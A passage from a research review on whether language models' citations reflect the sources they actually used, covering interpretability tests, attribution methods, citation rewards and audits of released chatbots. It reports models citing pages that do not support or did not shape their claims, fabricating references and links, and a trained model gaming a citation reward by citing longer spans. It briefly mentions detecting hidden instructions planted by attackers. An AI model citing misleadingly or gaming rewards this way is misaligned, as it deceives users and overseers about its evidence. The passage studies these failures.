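Wallat and colleagues point out that their test assumes the model's internal process stays the same when someone adds irrelevant text, and that checking this requires looking inside the model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a short document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how much this changed how likely the model was to open a citation bracket rather than end the sentence.

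For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", whether the model cited the document depended in large part on the name "Uganda" appearing in both the document and the question. The question's wording was the same in both runs, yet changing the model's internal state at "Uganda" in the question could restore or disrupt citing. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences, as it should have been if citing depended mainly on having taken the answer from the document. van Dort and Heuss conclude that a process running alongside answering can determine whether the model cites.

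This fits the planting tests, which suggest that models place citations by surface matching. But the experiment covered only one model and used short, similarly worded documents, one at a time. It examined whether the model cites at all, which may work differently from choosing among five passages. The method also finds influential places in the network without tracing the connections between them, so the separate process is still a hypothesis, though the results support it.

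### Changing the fact

Testing the first condition, by altering the relevant information, shows more directly where a claim came from. Abbas and colleagues find a value, typically a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it with a false one in every passage, including the titles, and ask the question again. If 1934 becomes 1960 on every page about the bridge, a model that answers 1960 took the year from the pages, and one that still answers 1934 used its memory.

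On ASQA's ambiguous factual questions, the share of clear cases in which the answer came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose with model size, reaching 13.3% at 14 billion parameters, probably because larger models remember more. An earlier version of the test left the titles unchanged, so some answers that came from the titles were counted as memory. Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

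The four larger models gave a citation for 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same share as for claims they took from the passages. Readers could therefore tell almost nothing from a citation about whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. The test had removed the original value from every passage, so each citation for a claim from memory pointed to a page that gave a different value.

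The rates depend on how implausible the false date is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the date was two to five years off, 8.2% when it was 18 to 40 years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Rejecting 1780 as a bridge's opening date may be good judgment. In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model did better than simply following the source or answering from memory, because it gave both dates and noted that the source seemed wrong.

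The test shows whether the model follows its memory or the passages when the two disagree. In ordinary use they mostly agree, so either one might have been enough to produce the answer. A model that follows the passages in a conflict may still rely on memory when there is no conflict, and in some cases there may be no single source to identify.

Abbas and colleagues also report that an entailment model, the kind of checker that ALCE uses, could not detect whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5, and checking the cited passage gave 0.53 on Qwen2.5-7B. They argue that support checks are inherently unable to detect this difference, because a model that answers from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its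 answer.

That argument holds for ordinary citations, but this experiment is poor evidence for it. None of the cited passages contained the remembered value, so a good checker should have rejected the claims as unsupported. The entailment model instead gave them slightly higher support scores on average. Its failure to notice a changed date, much like the judges' failure to notice wrong pages in Verma's legal test, is a fault of the checker rather than a limit on what checking support can do.

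### Removing the source

Another approach deletes passages instead of changing the facts in them. If a passage led the model to write a statement, deleting that passage should make the statement less probable. The simplest version deletes one passage at a time. This fails when two passages give the same date, because the model can still get the date from the one that remains.

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, removes many combinations of sentences instead. For each combination, it calculates the probability p that the model would still write the original statement. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

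ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight w₁ estimates how much that sentence contributed. Each sentence has a 50% chance of being removed, so two sentences that give the same date are both missing in about a quarter of the combinations, and both can receive a positive weight. The fitting method sets most weights to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 combinations were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

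The team tested the weights by deleting the highest-ranked sentences and measuring how far the statement's log-probability fell. Across three datasets and two small models, ContextCite's choices matched or beat those of simpler methods, such as picking the sentences most similar to the statement. When attackers had hidden instructions in the input, ContextCite ranked them as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time. Llama-3-8B was also better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the top-ranked sentences than when it saw the whole input.

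ContextCite needs at least dozens of extra calculations per statement and access to the model's probabilities, which an outsider often can't get from a commercial chatbot. It also works less well when the model learned the answer in training. Deleting every page about the bridge may then hardly lower the probability of "1934", whether or not the model took the date from those pages.

Abbas and colleagues measured how well such methods identify claims that a model made from memory. Removing one passage at a time gave an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model. The best of the ten methods compared the model's predictions at the exact position of the disputed value with all the passages and with none, and averaged 0.79. They concluded that even this method was too inaccurate to act on, because it detects whether the model had already learned the value rather than whether it took the value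 from the passages.

A detector's flags are less reliable when the errors it looks for are rare. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 claims come from the model's memory rather than the cited source, and that a detector catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging 27% of the rest, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.79 allows. It would flag 56 claims correctly and about 248 wrongly.

### Rewarding citations that the answer depends on

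Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned the removal test into a reward. Let r be a statement, C all the sentences in the input, and E the sentences that r cites. The reward adds two scores:

Drop = ln p(r | C) − ln p(r | C without E)

Hold = ln p(r | E) − ln p(r | C)

Drop is high if the statement becomes much less probable without the cited sentences, which suggests that they are necessary. Hold is high if the statement stays probable with only those sentences, which suggests that they are sufficient. The middle terms cancel, leaving

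Reward = ln p(r | E) − ln p(r | C without E)

Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.50 with the full input, 0.05 without the cited sentences and 0.40 with only those sentences. Drop is 2.30 and hold is −0.22, so the reward is their sum, 2.08. The reward is calculated entirely from the model's own probabilities, without a human or separate judge.

The team started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to cite sentences in long documents. For each statement, the model generated ten sets of citations and the system kept the set with the highest reward. This raised the average citation F1, which combines recall and precision, from 73.8 to 77.5 on the LongBench-Cite benchmark. Training the model to prefer the selected citations, with a variant of DPO, gave 77.9 without selection. Combining training and selection gave 79.1. The trained model's answers were about as correct as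 before.

This reward also had a shortcut, which was to cite more text. The selected citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained on them without a correction for length learned to cite more sentences. On HotpotQA, one of the benchmark's datasets, its precision fell from 77.9% to 62.9%, and its F1 ended lower than it started. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations, so that length no longer distinguished selected citations from rejected ones. With this change, precision rose to 82.3%.

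The reward is based on whether the model used the sentences it cites, but the reported gains are in how well those sentences support its statements, as judged by GPT-4o. The paper has no test like the value swap to show that the trained model relied more on what it cited. The comparison with ContextCite has the same limitation, because that method is built to find the sentences that caused a statement, but the paper scores it on how well they support the statement.

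The training also changes only the citations. Each pair of examples contains the same statements with different footnotes, so the model learns to cite more influential sentences but not to rely more on the documents. When a claim comes from the model's memory, the documents may have had little influence on it. If the statement's probability is 0.50 with the full input, 0.45 without the cited sentences and 0.48 with only those sentences, the reward is just 0.06, but leaving out the citation could score even lower. With nothing cited, the formula compares the statement's probability without any documents to its probability with all of them. If removing the documents lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.44, the reward is −0.13, so the reward favours keeping a citation that made almost no difference.

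A more recent method, *REFACT* (2026), rewards small Qwen3 models for citing facts in their step-by-step reasoning. One reward is for citing facts that trace back to the source, and another is for citing enough facts to answer the question. The first reward alone had mixed effects, but using both gave the best average performance. The second reward resembles SelfCite's sufficiency test, and a model that learned the answer in training could still earn it by citing facts it didn't need.

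Khan and Bhuyan suggest, but have not tried, using the planting test during training, so that a model loses reward when its citation follows the planted words. This would take few resources and need no judge, but a model that recalls an answer and then picks a passage by its meaning would avoid the penalty.

Wallat and colleagues argue that when a statement comes from memory, the model should omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. Current rewards discourage this, because both ALCE's measure and DR Tulu's reward penalise uncited claims. A model that attributed a statement to its memory would score lower than one that found and cited a page supporting the same statement.

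## How often cited sources support the claims in practice

Most of the experiments described above used small open models in controlled settings. To test released chatbots, auditors ask them realistic questions, open the cited pages, and judge whether each page supports the claim it is cited for. In audits from 2026, the share of citations judged to support their claims ranged from 24% to 88%, depending on the system. Some of that spread arises because chatbots really do vary, but much of it comes from differences in what the auditors count and how strictly they judge.

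### Citations, statements and whole answers

Suppose that sources support 90% of a chatbot's statements, and that whether one statement has support doesn't affect the chance that another does. The chance that every statement in a ten-statement answer has support is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. An auditor could therefore report, for the same set of answers, that 90% of statements have support or that about 65% of answers contain at least one unsupported statement.

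Real failures aren't independent, so nobody can convert between the share of supported statements and the share of fully supported answers without the underlying data. For example, 100 answers of ten statements each might contain 100 unsupported statements in total. If those all fall in ten answers, 90% of the answers are fully supported, but if every answer contains one, no answer is fully supported.

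The share of supported claims depends on whether one counts sentences or citations. In an early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people judge cited answers from four search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, but 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Sentences without a citation lower the first figure but don't affect the second. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) still quotes the 51.5% figure.

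### Medical answers

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) presents SourceCheckup, a system that generates medical questions from health websites, splits each chatbot answer into statements, and uses a language model to judge whether the cited sources support them. The final version, published in *Nature Communications* in April 2025, covered seven models and 800 questions. Across the seven models, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. GPT-4o with web search performed best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

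GPT-4o's two figures show that its unsupported statements were strongly concentrated in some answers and absent from others. If 70% of statements had support and failures were independent, an answer with just two statements would have full support only 49% of the time. Medical answers are usually longer, so they would have full support even less often.

Three doctors checked 284 of the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with their consensus 88% of the time, and any two of the doctors agreed with each other 83% to 88% of the time, so using a single doctor instead of the judge would have changed some verdicts without making them clearly more reliable. The study also found that models did much worse on sets of questions whose answers contained more statements. The arithmetic above predicts this for whole answers, but it doesn't explain why the share of individual statements with support also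 fell.

Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026), in *VERICITE*, report lower figures. They gave four language models 500 biomedical questions from the BioASQ collection, along with three or five abstracts from the medical database PubMed. An entailment model then judged whether each cited abstract supported the sentence that cited it. It found support in 27% to 41% of these sentence-abstract pairs, and the share fell further when the language models received up to 15 abstracts.

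Poor search results could explain this, because a model can't cite the right abstract if it never receives it. So the team ran the test again with the documents that BioASQ lists as containing the answer. The answers got better, but citation support did not improve substantially. The main fault therefore seems to lie in how the models write and place their citations. (Ma and colleagues call their measure "citation faithfulness", but it tests support, not whether the model relied on the abstract.)

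The low level of support is harder to interpret. If a sentence combines facts from two abstracts and cites both, a judge that reads one abstract at a time may reject both citations, even though the abstracts together support the sentence. SourceCheckup's judge checked individual statements and could use any kind of web page. Because of these differences, the gap between 70% and 41% is not evidence that models cite PubMed abstracts worse than they cite websites.

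### News answers

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, professional journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed nearly 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers were in 14 languages, and the journalists judged each one as a whole.

The EBU (2025) announced in October that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had a serious problem with sources, and 20% had a major problem with accuracy. The 31% includes answers that gave no source, and an answer with one badly wrong attribution counts the same as an answer with five, so the figure doesn't measure the share of citations that fail to support their claims.

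The average is also not typical of any of the four assistants. According to the EBU and BBC report, 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research organisation, repeated the study and presented its results in January 2026. In *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, Markowska (2026) describes the results as similar to those from other countries and languages.

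A smaller test, described in Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, produced worse results. Every day for a month, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Québec and the exact address of at least one article about each. Of the 839 links he received, 311 led to an article, 239 were incomplete and 140 didn't work. For the rest, the chatbot had invented the source or linked to something other than news, such as a government page. The chatbots' summaries matched only 142 of the 311 articles, or 17% of all the links.

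Roy used one prompt and judged the results alone. His request was also hard, since search indexes may not have included local news from the same day yet. But he explicitly asked for links to articles, and in most cases the chatbots failed to provide them, so there was no cited article to check for support.

### Research agents with working links

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which run dozens of searches and then write a long report with citations throughout. The questions came from a pool of 130 in two benchmarks for such agents, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. Software extracted each sentence with its citation, fetched the cited page, and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's facts. A language model judged the last two.

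If the sentence stated both the Harwick footbridge's opening date and its cost, a page that gives only the date would pass the first two tests but fail the third. The table shows nine of the 14 models.

| Model | Link works | Page relevant | Facts match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
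| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |

Fewer than half of the citations in GPT-5.4's reports supported the facts attached to them, even though only one of its 2,159 links failed and more than nine in ten pages were on topic. A reader who clicked a link and skimmed the page would therefore find little wrong. Verma's legal test showed that model judges, too, easily mistake a page on the right topic for support.

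Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but their test compares a sentence with a page and doesn't check whether either is true. Their scoring is also strict. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to every preceding sentence that has no citation of its own, so a model that cites once per paragraph may fail on a sentence of its own commentary. The judge also counts uncertain cases as failures.

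Each model seems to have answered 30 questions, not 130, since the share of questions for which it produced a usable report is always a multiple of one thirtieth (83.3%, 93.3%, 96.7% and so on). The score for Pixtral Large, an open model that produced a usable report 16.7% of the time, would then be based on five reports. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

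### Does more searching help?

To test whether agents that read more cite better, Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls (searches and page visits) and measured how often the facts matched the cited sources.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
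| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 lost 62 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22, while links and relevance stayed above 92%. The proposed explanation is that a model with more material in its input is more likely to mix up which page contained which fact.

That may be right, but the test doesn't compare citations for the same claims. An agent with 150 tool calls can attempt more specific claims, and has more chances to get one wrong, than an agent with two, which can write little beyond the easily supported claims in its first pages. So the decline doesn't show that extra searching makes a model worse at citing a given claim.

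The size of the decline is uncertain too. The paper doesn't report the number of citations at each setting. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main comparison, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls. That is higher than its score in this test at any setting above two calls. Chance or the choice of questions may explain much of its fall to 16.7% at 150 calls. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell more steadily, and most of the drop had occurred by 50 calls.

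Seo and colleagues found that answers with more citations did not have a higher share of citations without support. The share was 33.7% in answers with one to five citations and 28.2% in answers with more than 20.

### Real pages that don't contain the claim

That dataset, called CITETRACE, is by far the largest of these audits. The team took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects such as law, medicine and programming. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they put every question to ten models with web search, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The models returned 1.27 million citations. The software fetched the pages behind 63% of them, and 761,495 remained after further filtering.

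GPT-4o mini compared each citation's text with the cited page and graded it on five levels. A citation failed if the page contained none of the claim, or only something loosely related. Overall, 30.6% of citations failed. Failure rates for individual models ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9%, and GPT-5's was 42.3%. The lowest level is labelled "fabricated", which here means that the page is real but doesn't contain the claim.

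The judge's verdicts agreed well with people's on a sample of 200 citations (Cohen's kappa 0.858). Its threshold is lenient, because a citation passes if the page contains the claim in some form. For example, a citation passes if the page says that a treatment may help and the answer says that it does. It also passes if the answer reverses what the page says. Such cases were rare, as most citations had either full support or none.

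The comparison between companies is less reliable than the overall rate. OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity mark citations with a number or index in the text, so the team treated the last two sentences before each mark as the claim. Anthropic and Google return the cited text as a separate block. The two-sentence window can include a sentence that the citation was not meant to cover, which would make OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity look worse.

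Seo and colleagues describe all their failure rates as lower bounds because their software failed to fetch forums and blogs more often than other pages. That reasoning works for their separate measure of source quality but not for support, since a forum post may back a claim as well as any other page. The software also kept only the first 50,000 characters of a page, so a claim supported only near the end of a long document would have counted as a failure.

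### A supported claim from a poor source

The measure of source quality covers whether a page is a reasonable place to get the information, which the other audits leave out. The team scored each combination of subject and source type, and panels of specialists checked the scores. A forum, for example, gets the highest score for a programming question and the lowest for a medical one. Overall, 27.1% of citations pointed to unsuitable sources. The share was 38.3% in medicine, law and finance, and 21.1% in other subjects.

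The models with the best-supported citations didn't choose the best sources. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of unsupported citations, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but had one of the highest rates of unsupported citations. The paper presents this as a trade-off, but the evidence for a general rule is weak. Models from the same company behaved so similarly that the ten models amount to little more than five independent cases.

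Differences between companies accounted for 88% of the variation in support and 96% of the variation in source quality, and larger models did hardly better than smaller ones from the same company. Each company's models share a search engine, which probably determines much of what they can cite. Perplexity was the exception. Its reasoning model cited half as often as its standard model and had an unsupported rate of 18.0%, compared with 34.1% for the standard model. The quality of their sources was almost the same.

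All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. The Anthropic models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and all of their citations supported the claims. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed to support the claims.

The study also reports how often an answer contains at least one unsupported citation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 13.1% of its citations lacked support. If failures were independent and every answer had the same number of citations, 83% of its answers would contain at least one unsupported citation. The measured figure was 62.9%, so the failures clustered here too, or fell disproportionately in answers with many citations.

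The paper's claim that up to 96% of users encounter a misleading citation is based on answers from a single model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning. The 96% is the share of those answers in which at least one citation failed on support, source quality, or whether the page's purpose suited the question. An answer with nine fully supportive citations would still count toward the 96% if one of them led to a blog about a medical matter.

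### References that don't exist

A fabricated reference has no page to compare with the claim, so the auditor searches for the work itself. Models that cite from memory fabricate the most references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, described earlier, tested models on biomedical questions and collected 24,518 responses. Of these, 55.4% gave a title that the search could not find, 12.0% named a real paper with identifiers that led elsewhere or nowhere, 1.7% declined, and 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier. The author list was correct in only 51.7% of that last group, so roughly one response in six got the paper, the identifier and the authors right.

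Some of these references end up in published work. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes an analysis by Ansari of 100 fabricated references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Two thirds were entirely made up, and all 100 had several wrong details.

Such finds show that the problem exists but not how common it is. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. Software looked up each cited title in two large catalogues, cleaned up the titles it couldn't match, and finally tried Google Scholar.

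An unmatched title may be invented, but it may also belong to an obscure report, or the software may have misread it. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not try to classify individual references. The share of unmatched titles was stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They treated that earlier share as the normal level of error and counted only the excess above it.

By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The team estimated that there were 146,932 non-existent references in these four collections in 2025, assuming the trend continued to December.

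The method assumes that nothing else caused the rise. In support of this, the excess was larger in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same held for individual papers within arXiv. The estimate may be too low, because the search accepted any reference whose title existed, even if the authors or year were wrong. The method can't identify which chatbots the authors used or whether those chatbots had web search.

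These rates are far below 55% because authors write most of their references themselves and catch some of the fabricated ones. The rates measure the fabrications left in papers, not how often chatbots fail. There are often only one or two in a paper that otherwise looks normal, so editors can easily miss them. An estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When the team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there.

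### What retrieval removes and what it leaves

Retrieval removes most fabricated references. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links given by ten systems that had web search. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had never stored a copy. By this test, 3.0% to 13.3% of links were invented. In total, 5.4% to 18.5% of links didn't work, including links to pages that had once existed.

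Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest rate of invented links. It gave 113 links per question, so a typical report would have contained about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's research agent invented 3.5% of its links. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, while Google's may combine patterns from several real addresses into a new one. They could not confirm this because they had no access to either system's design.

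Dead links made up 5.4% of GPT-4.1's links, and the archive had no record of any of these dead links. In the logs behind *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, 6.2% of GPT-4.1's links had not come from its search results. These similar figures suggest that the model was still writing some addresses from memory.

Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links conservative, but the rates may be too high because the archive doesn't cover the whole web. A real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would count as invented. A chatbot can also invent an address for a real article, so these links aren't equivalent to the non-existent papers above.

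Models can often fix dead links if they have a tool that tests links and can replace the ones that fail. With such a tool, the share of dead links on 435 questions fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, used the same tool but kept proposing links already flagged as dead, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. The tool checks only that a page exists, so a model could pass by replacing an invented address with a working page on the same topic that doesn't contain the claim.

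Legal research tools still make errors when their sources come from a controlled collection. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve from the companies' own legal databases. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 did. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it got the law or the facts wrong, or if it cited a source that doesn't support its claims, so an answer could fail even if every case it cited was real.

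### Have the rates fallen?

The audits of citation support can't be lined up to show a trend, because no two of them measure the same thing.

| Audit | Systems | Questions | Judge | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2023) | 4 search engines | general | people | sentence | 51.5% fully supported |
| SourceCheckup (2025) | 7 models | 800, medical | language model | statement | about 70% supported (GPT-4o with search) |
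| EBU (2025) | 4 assistants | news | journalists | answer | 31% with serious sourcing problems |
| Ma and colleagues (2026) | 4 models with PubMed | 500, biomedical | entailment model | sentence and citation | 27–41% supported |
| Onweller and colleagues (2026) | 14 research agents | from a pool of 130 | language model | sentence and citation | 24–77% supported |
| Seo and colleagues (2026) | 10 models with search | 11,200, from Stack Exchange | language model | citation | 69.4% not failed |

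Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that 74.5% of citations supported the claims they were attached to, and Seo and colleagues found 69.4% in 2026. The two studies used different questions, judges and rules for partial support, so we can't conclude from the lower figure that citations have got worse.

Changing the rule for classifying links can reverse a ranking. On the full set of questions, Rao and colleagues found that 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On the sample of 435 questions, they used the link tool's own categories to score the models' links before the models had used the tool. The rates were then 16.0% for GPT-5.1 and 4.9% for Claude.

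Comparisons within a single study are more useful, and the results are mixed. In the test of research agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored seven points higher than Sonnet 4.5 on how often its facts matched the cited sources. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2. If each model answered only 30 questions, the smaller gaps could be chance. Overall, the results show no sign of steady improvement from one version to the next. This fits the finding that a company's search engine affects its citations more than the size of its model does.

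News answers did improve. A BBC study in February 2025 found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news. The figure for such questions was 37% in the EBU study, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This is the closest thing to a repeated measurement, but it covers every kind of problem, including inaccuracy and missing context, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better sourcing.

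Chatbots probably also fabricate fewer references from memory than they used to. In the biomedical test, the five models released in 2026 did better than the 26 as a whole (35.3% against 55.4%), partly because one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, often declined to answer. The number of non-existent references in scientific papers was still rising when Zhao and colleagues' data ended. That number can rise even if chatbots fabricate less, because it also depends on how many researchers use chatbots and how carefully they check the references.

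Measuring progress in citation support would require asking each new model the same questions, with the same judge and scoring rule. DW, one of the participating broadcasters, reports in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the EBU was looking for ways to repeat its study on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the figures in circulation in July 2026 were still those from October 2025.

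## Whether cited answers are more often true

An answer can agree with the page it cites and still be false, so checking answers against their sources can't show whether citing makes them true more often. That requires checking them against the facts. The WebGPT and GopherCite papers both report such checks on the same set of questions, and their results seem to contradict each other.

### Two systems and one set of trick questions

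The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. Graders mark each answer for truth and for informativeness. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so a model that always gave that answer would score 100% for truth but 0% for answers that are both true and informative.

Nakano and colleagues report that the best WebGPT system gave true answers 75% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. People did better, but WebGPT models of every size scored higher than every version of GPT-3 on both measures. GPT-3's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror was seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT's was that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry.

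Menick and colleagues tested a GopherCite model that had only supervised training and that returned the best of 16 answers. They compared it with Gopher, the model it was built from, which answered without sources.

| System | True | Informative | True and informative | Supported and plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% | not applicable |
| GopherCite | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% | 59.3% |

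GopherCite's answers were true less often than Gopher's because Gopher gave more non-answers, which counted as true. About 10% of Gopher's answers were true but uninformative, compared with 0.2% of GopherCite's. The two models gave true and informative answers about equally often. Search and citation training therefore made GopherCite more likely to give informative answers to these questions, but nearly all of the additional informative answers were false.

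The same answers received both kinds of rating, so a rough calculation is possible. Even if every true answer was also supported and plausible, at least 36.9% of all the answers (59.3 minus 22.4) were supported, plausible and false, which is more than six in ten of those that passed the support test. The share would be much lower on ordinary questions, because TruthfulQA deliberately collects questions whose false answers are easy to find in writing.

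### Why WebGPT did better

One likely reason is the choice of sources. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering and their own instructions that contractors should prefer trustworthy references. GopherCite's software passed on whatever pages Google returned, and the model treated them all as reliable.

GopherCite's raters were instructed to reject answers they knew to be false. But the training data contained no fiction, satire or advertising slogans, so the team never noticed how raters would treat answers based on them. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked the answer as supported, although their comments suggest they knew it wasn't literally true.

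The Red Bull answer, "wings", shows a problem with requiring GopherCite to support every answer with a quotation. Hardly anyone has written that the drink doesn't make people grow wings, so GopherCite would have had nothing to quote for a truthful answer, but it could quote the company's slogan for the false one. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, it correctly answered "all of it", because the misconception that people use only part of their brain is common enough that someone has published a correction. WebGPT's rules were probably more forgiving, since its raters accepted common knowledge without a reference.

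The two tests also differ in ways that make comparing 75% with 22.4% unreliable. Nakano and colleagues cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and removed any unfinished sentence at the end. Shorter answers have fewer chances to be wrong, and about 3% of the answers ended up empty and counted as true. People graded WebGPT's answers, but GPT-3's were graded with an automatic metric. GopherCite's graders saw each answer without its quotation, next to the dataset's own lists of correct and incorrect answers. The underlying models differed too. It is more informative to compare each system with its own base model. WebGPT clearly improved on its base model, while GopherCite scored about the same as its own.

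### What a quotation can't establish

Some true claims can't be proved by a single quotation, even a perfect one from a careful source. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Probably no page contains this statement, so supporting it with quotations would require quoting the occupations of every president. For such cases, they suggest a kind of debate in which a second model looks for a counterexample and the claim stands if it finds none.

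Debate helps less with statistical claims. Suppose a chatbot says that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". Someone could check this by counting the articles that contain it, but no passage from any one article is evidence either way. Other claims have to be inferred from two facts on two different pages. GopherCite couldn't support these because it could give only one quotation per answer.

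On contested subjects, a quotation shows only that somebody holds a view. An answer that states the view as fact and cites that person will pass a support check, even though it leaves out the disagreement. So will an answer that cites a majority opinion and presents it as settled.

Finally, the source may be wrong. A list of approved sources would reduce this problem, but Menick and colleagues point out that even Wikipedia contains errors and biases, and that no list could cover every claim people ask about. Deciding which sources to trust is also hard, and citing was supposed to make that judgment, among others, easier for raters.

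### Accuracy with and without search

The broadest recent comparison of models on factual questions is Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). Three of its four tests are relevant to citing. In Parametric, models answer 2,104 questions from memory. In Search, they answer 1,884 questions, many of which take several steps, and all use the same search engine. In Grounding, they write long answers based only on a supplied document, and each answer is checked for agreement with that document. The table shows six of the 15 models.

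| Model | Memory: correct | Memory: declined | Search: correct | Search: declined | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 4.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 9.1% | 69.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 74.8% | 7.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 16.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 22.5% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 12.6% | 74.2% |

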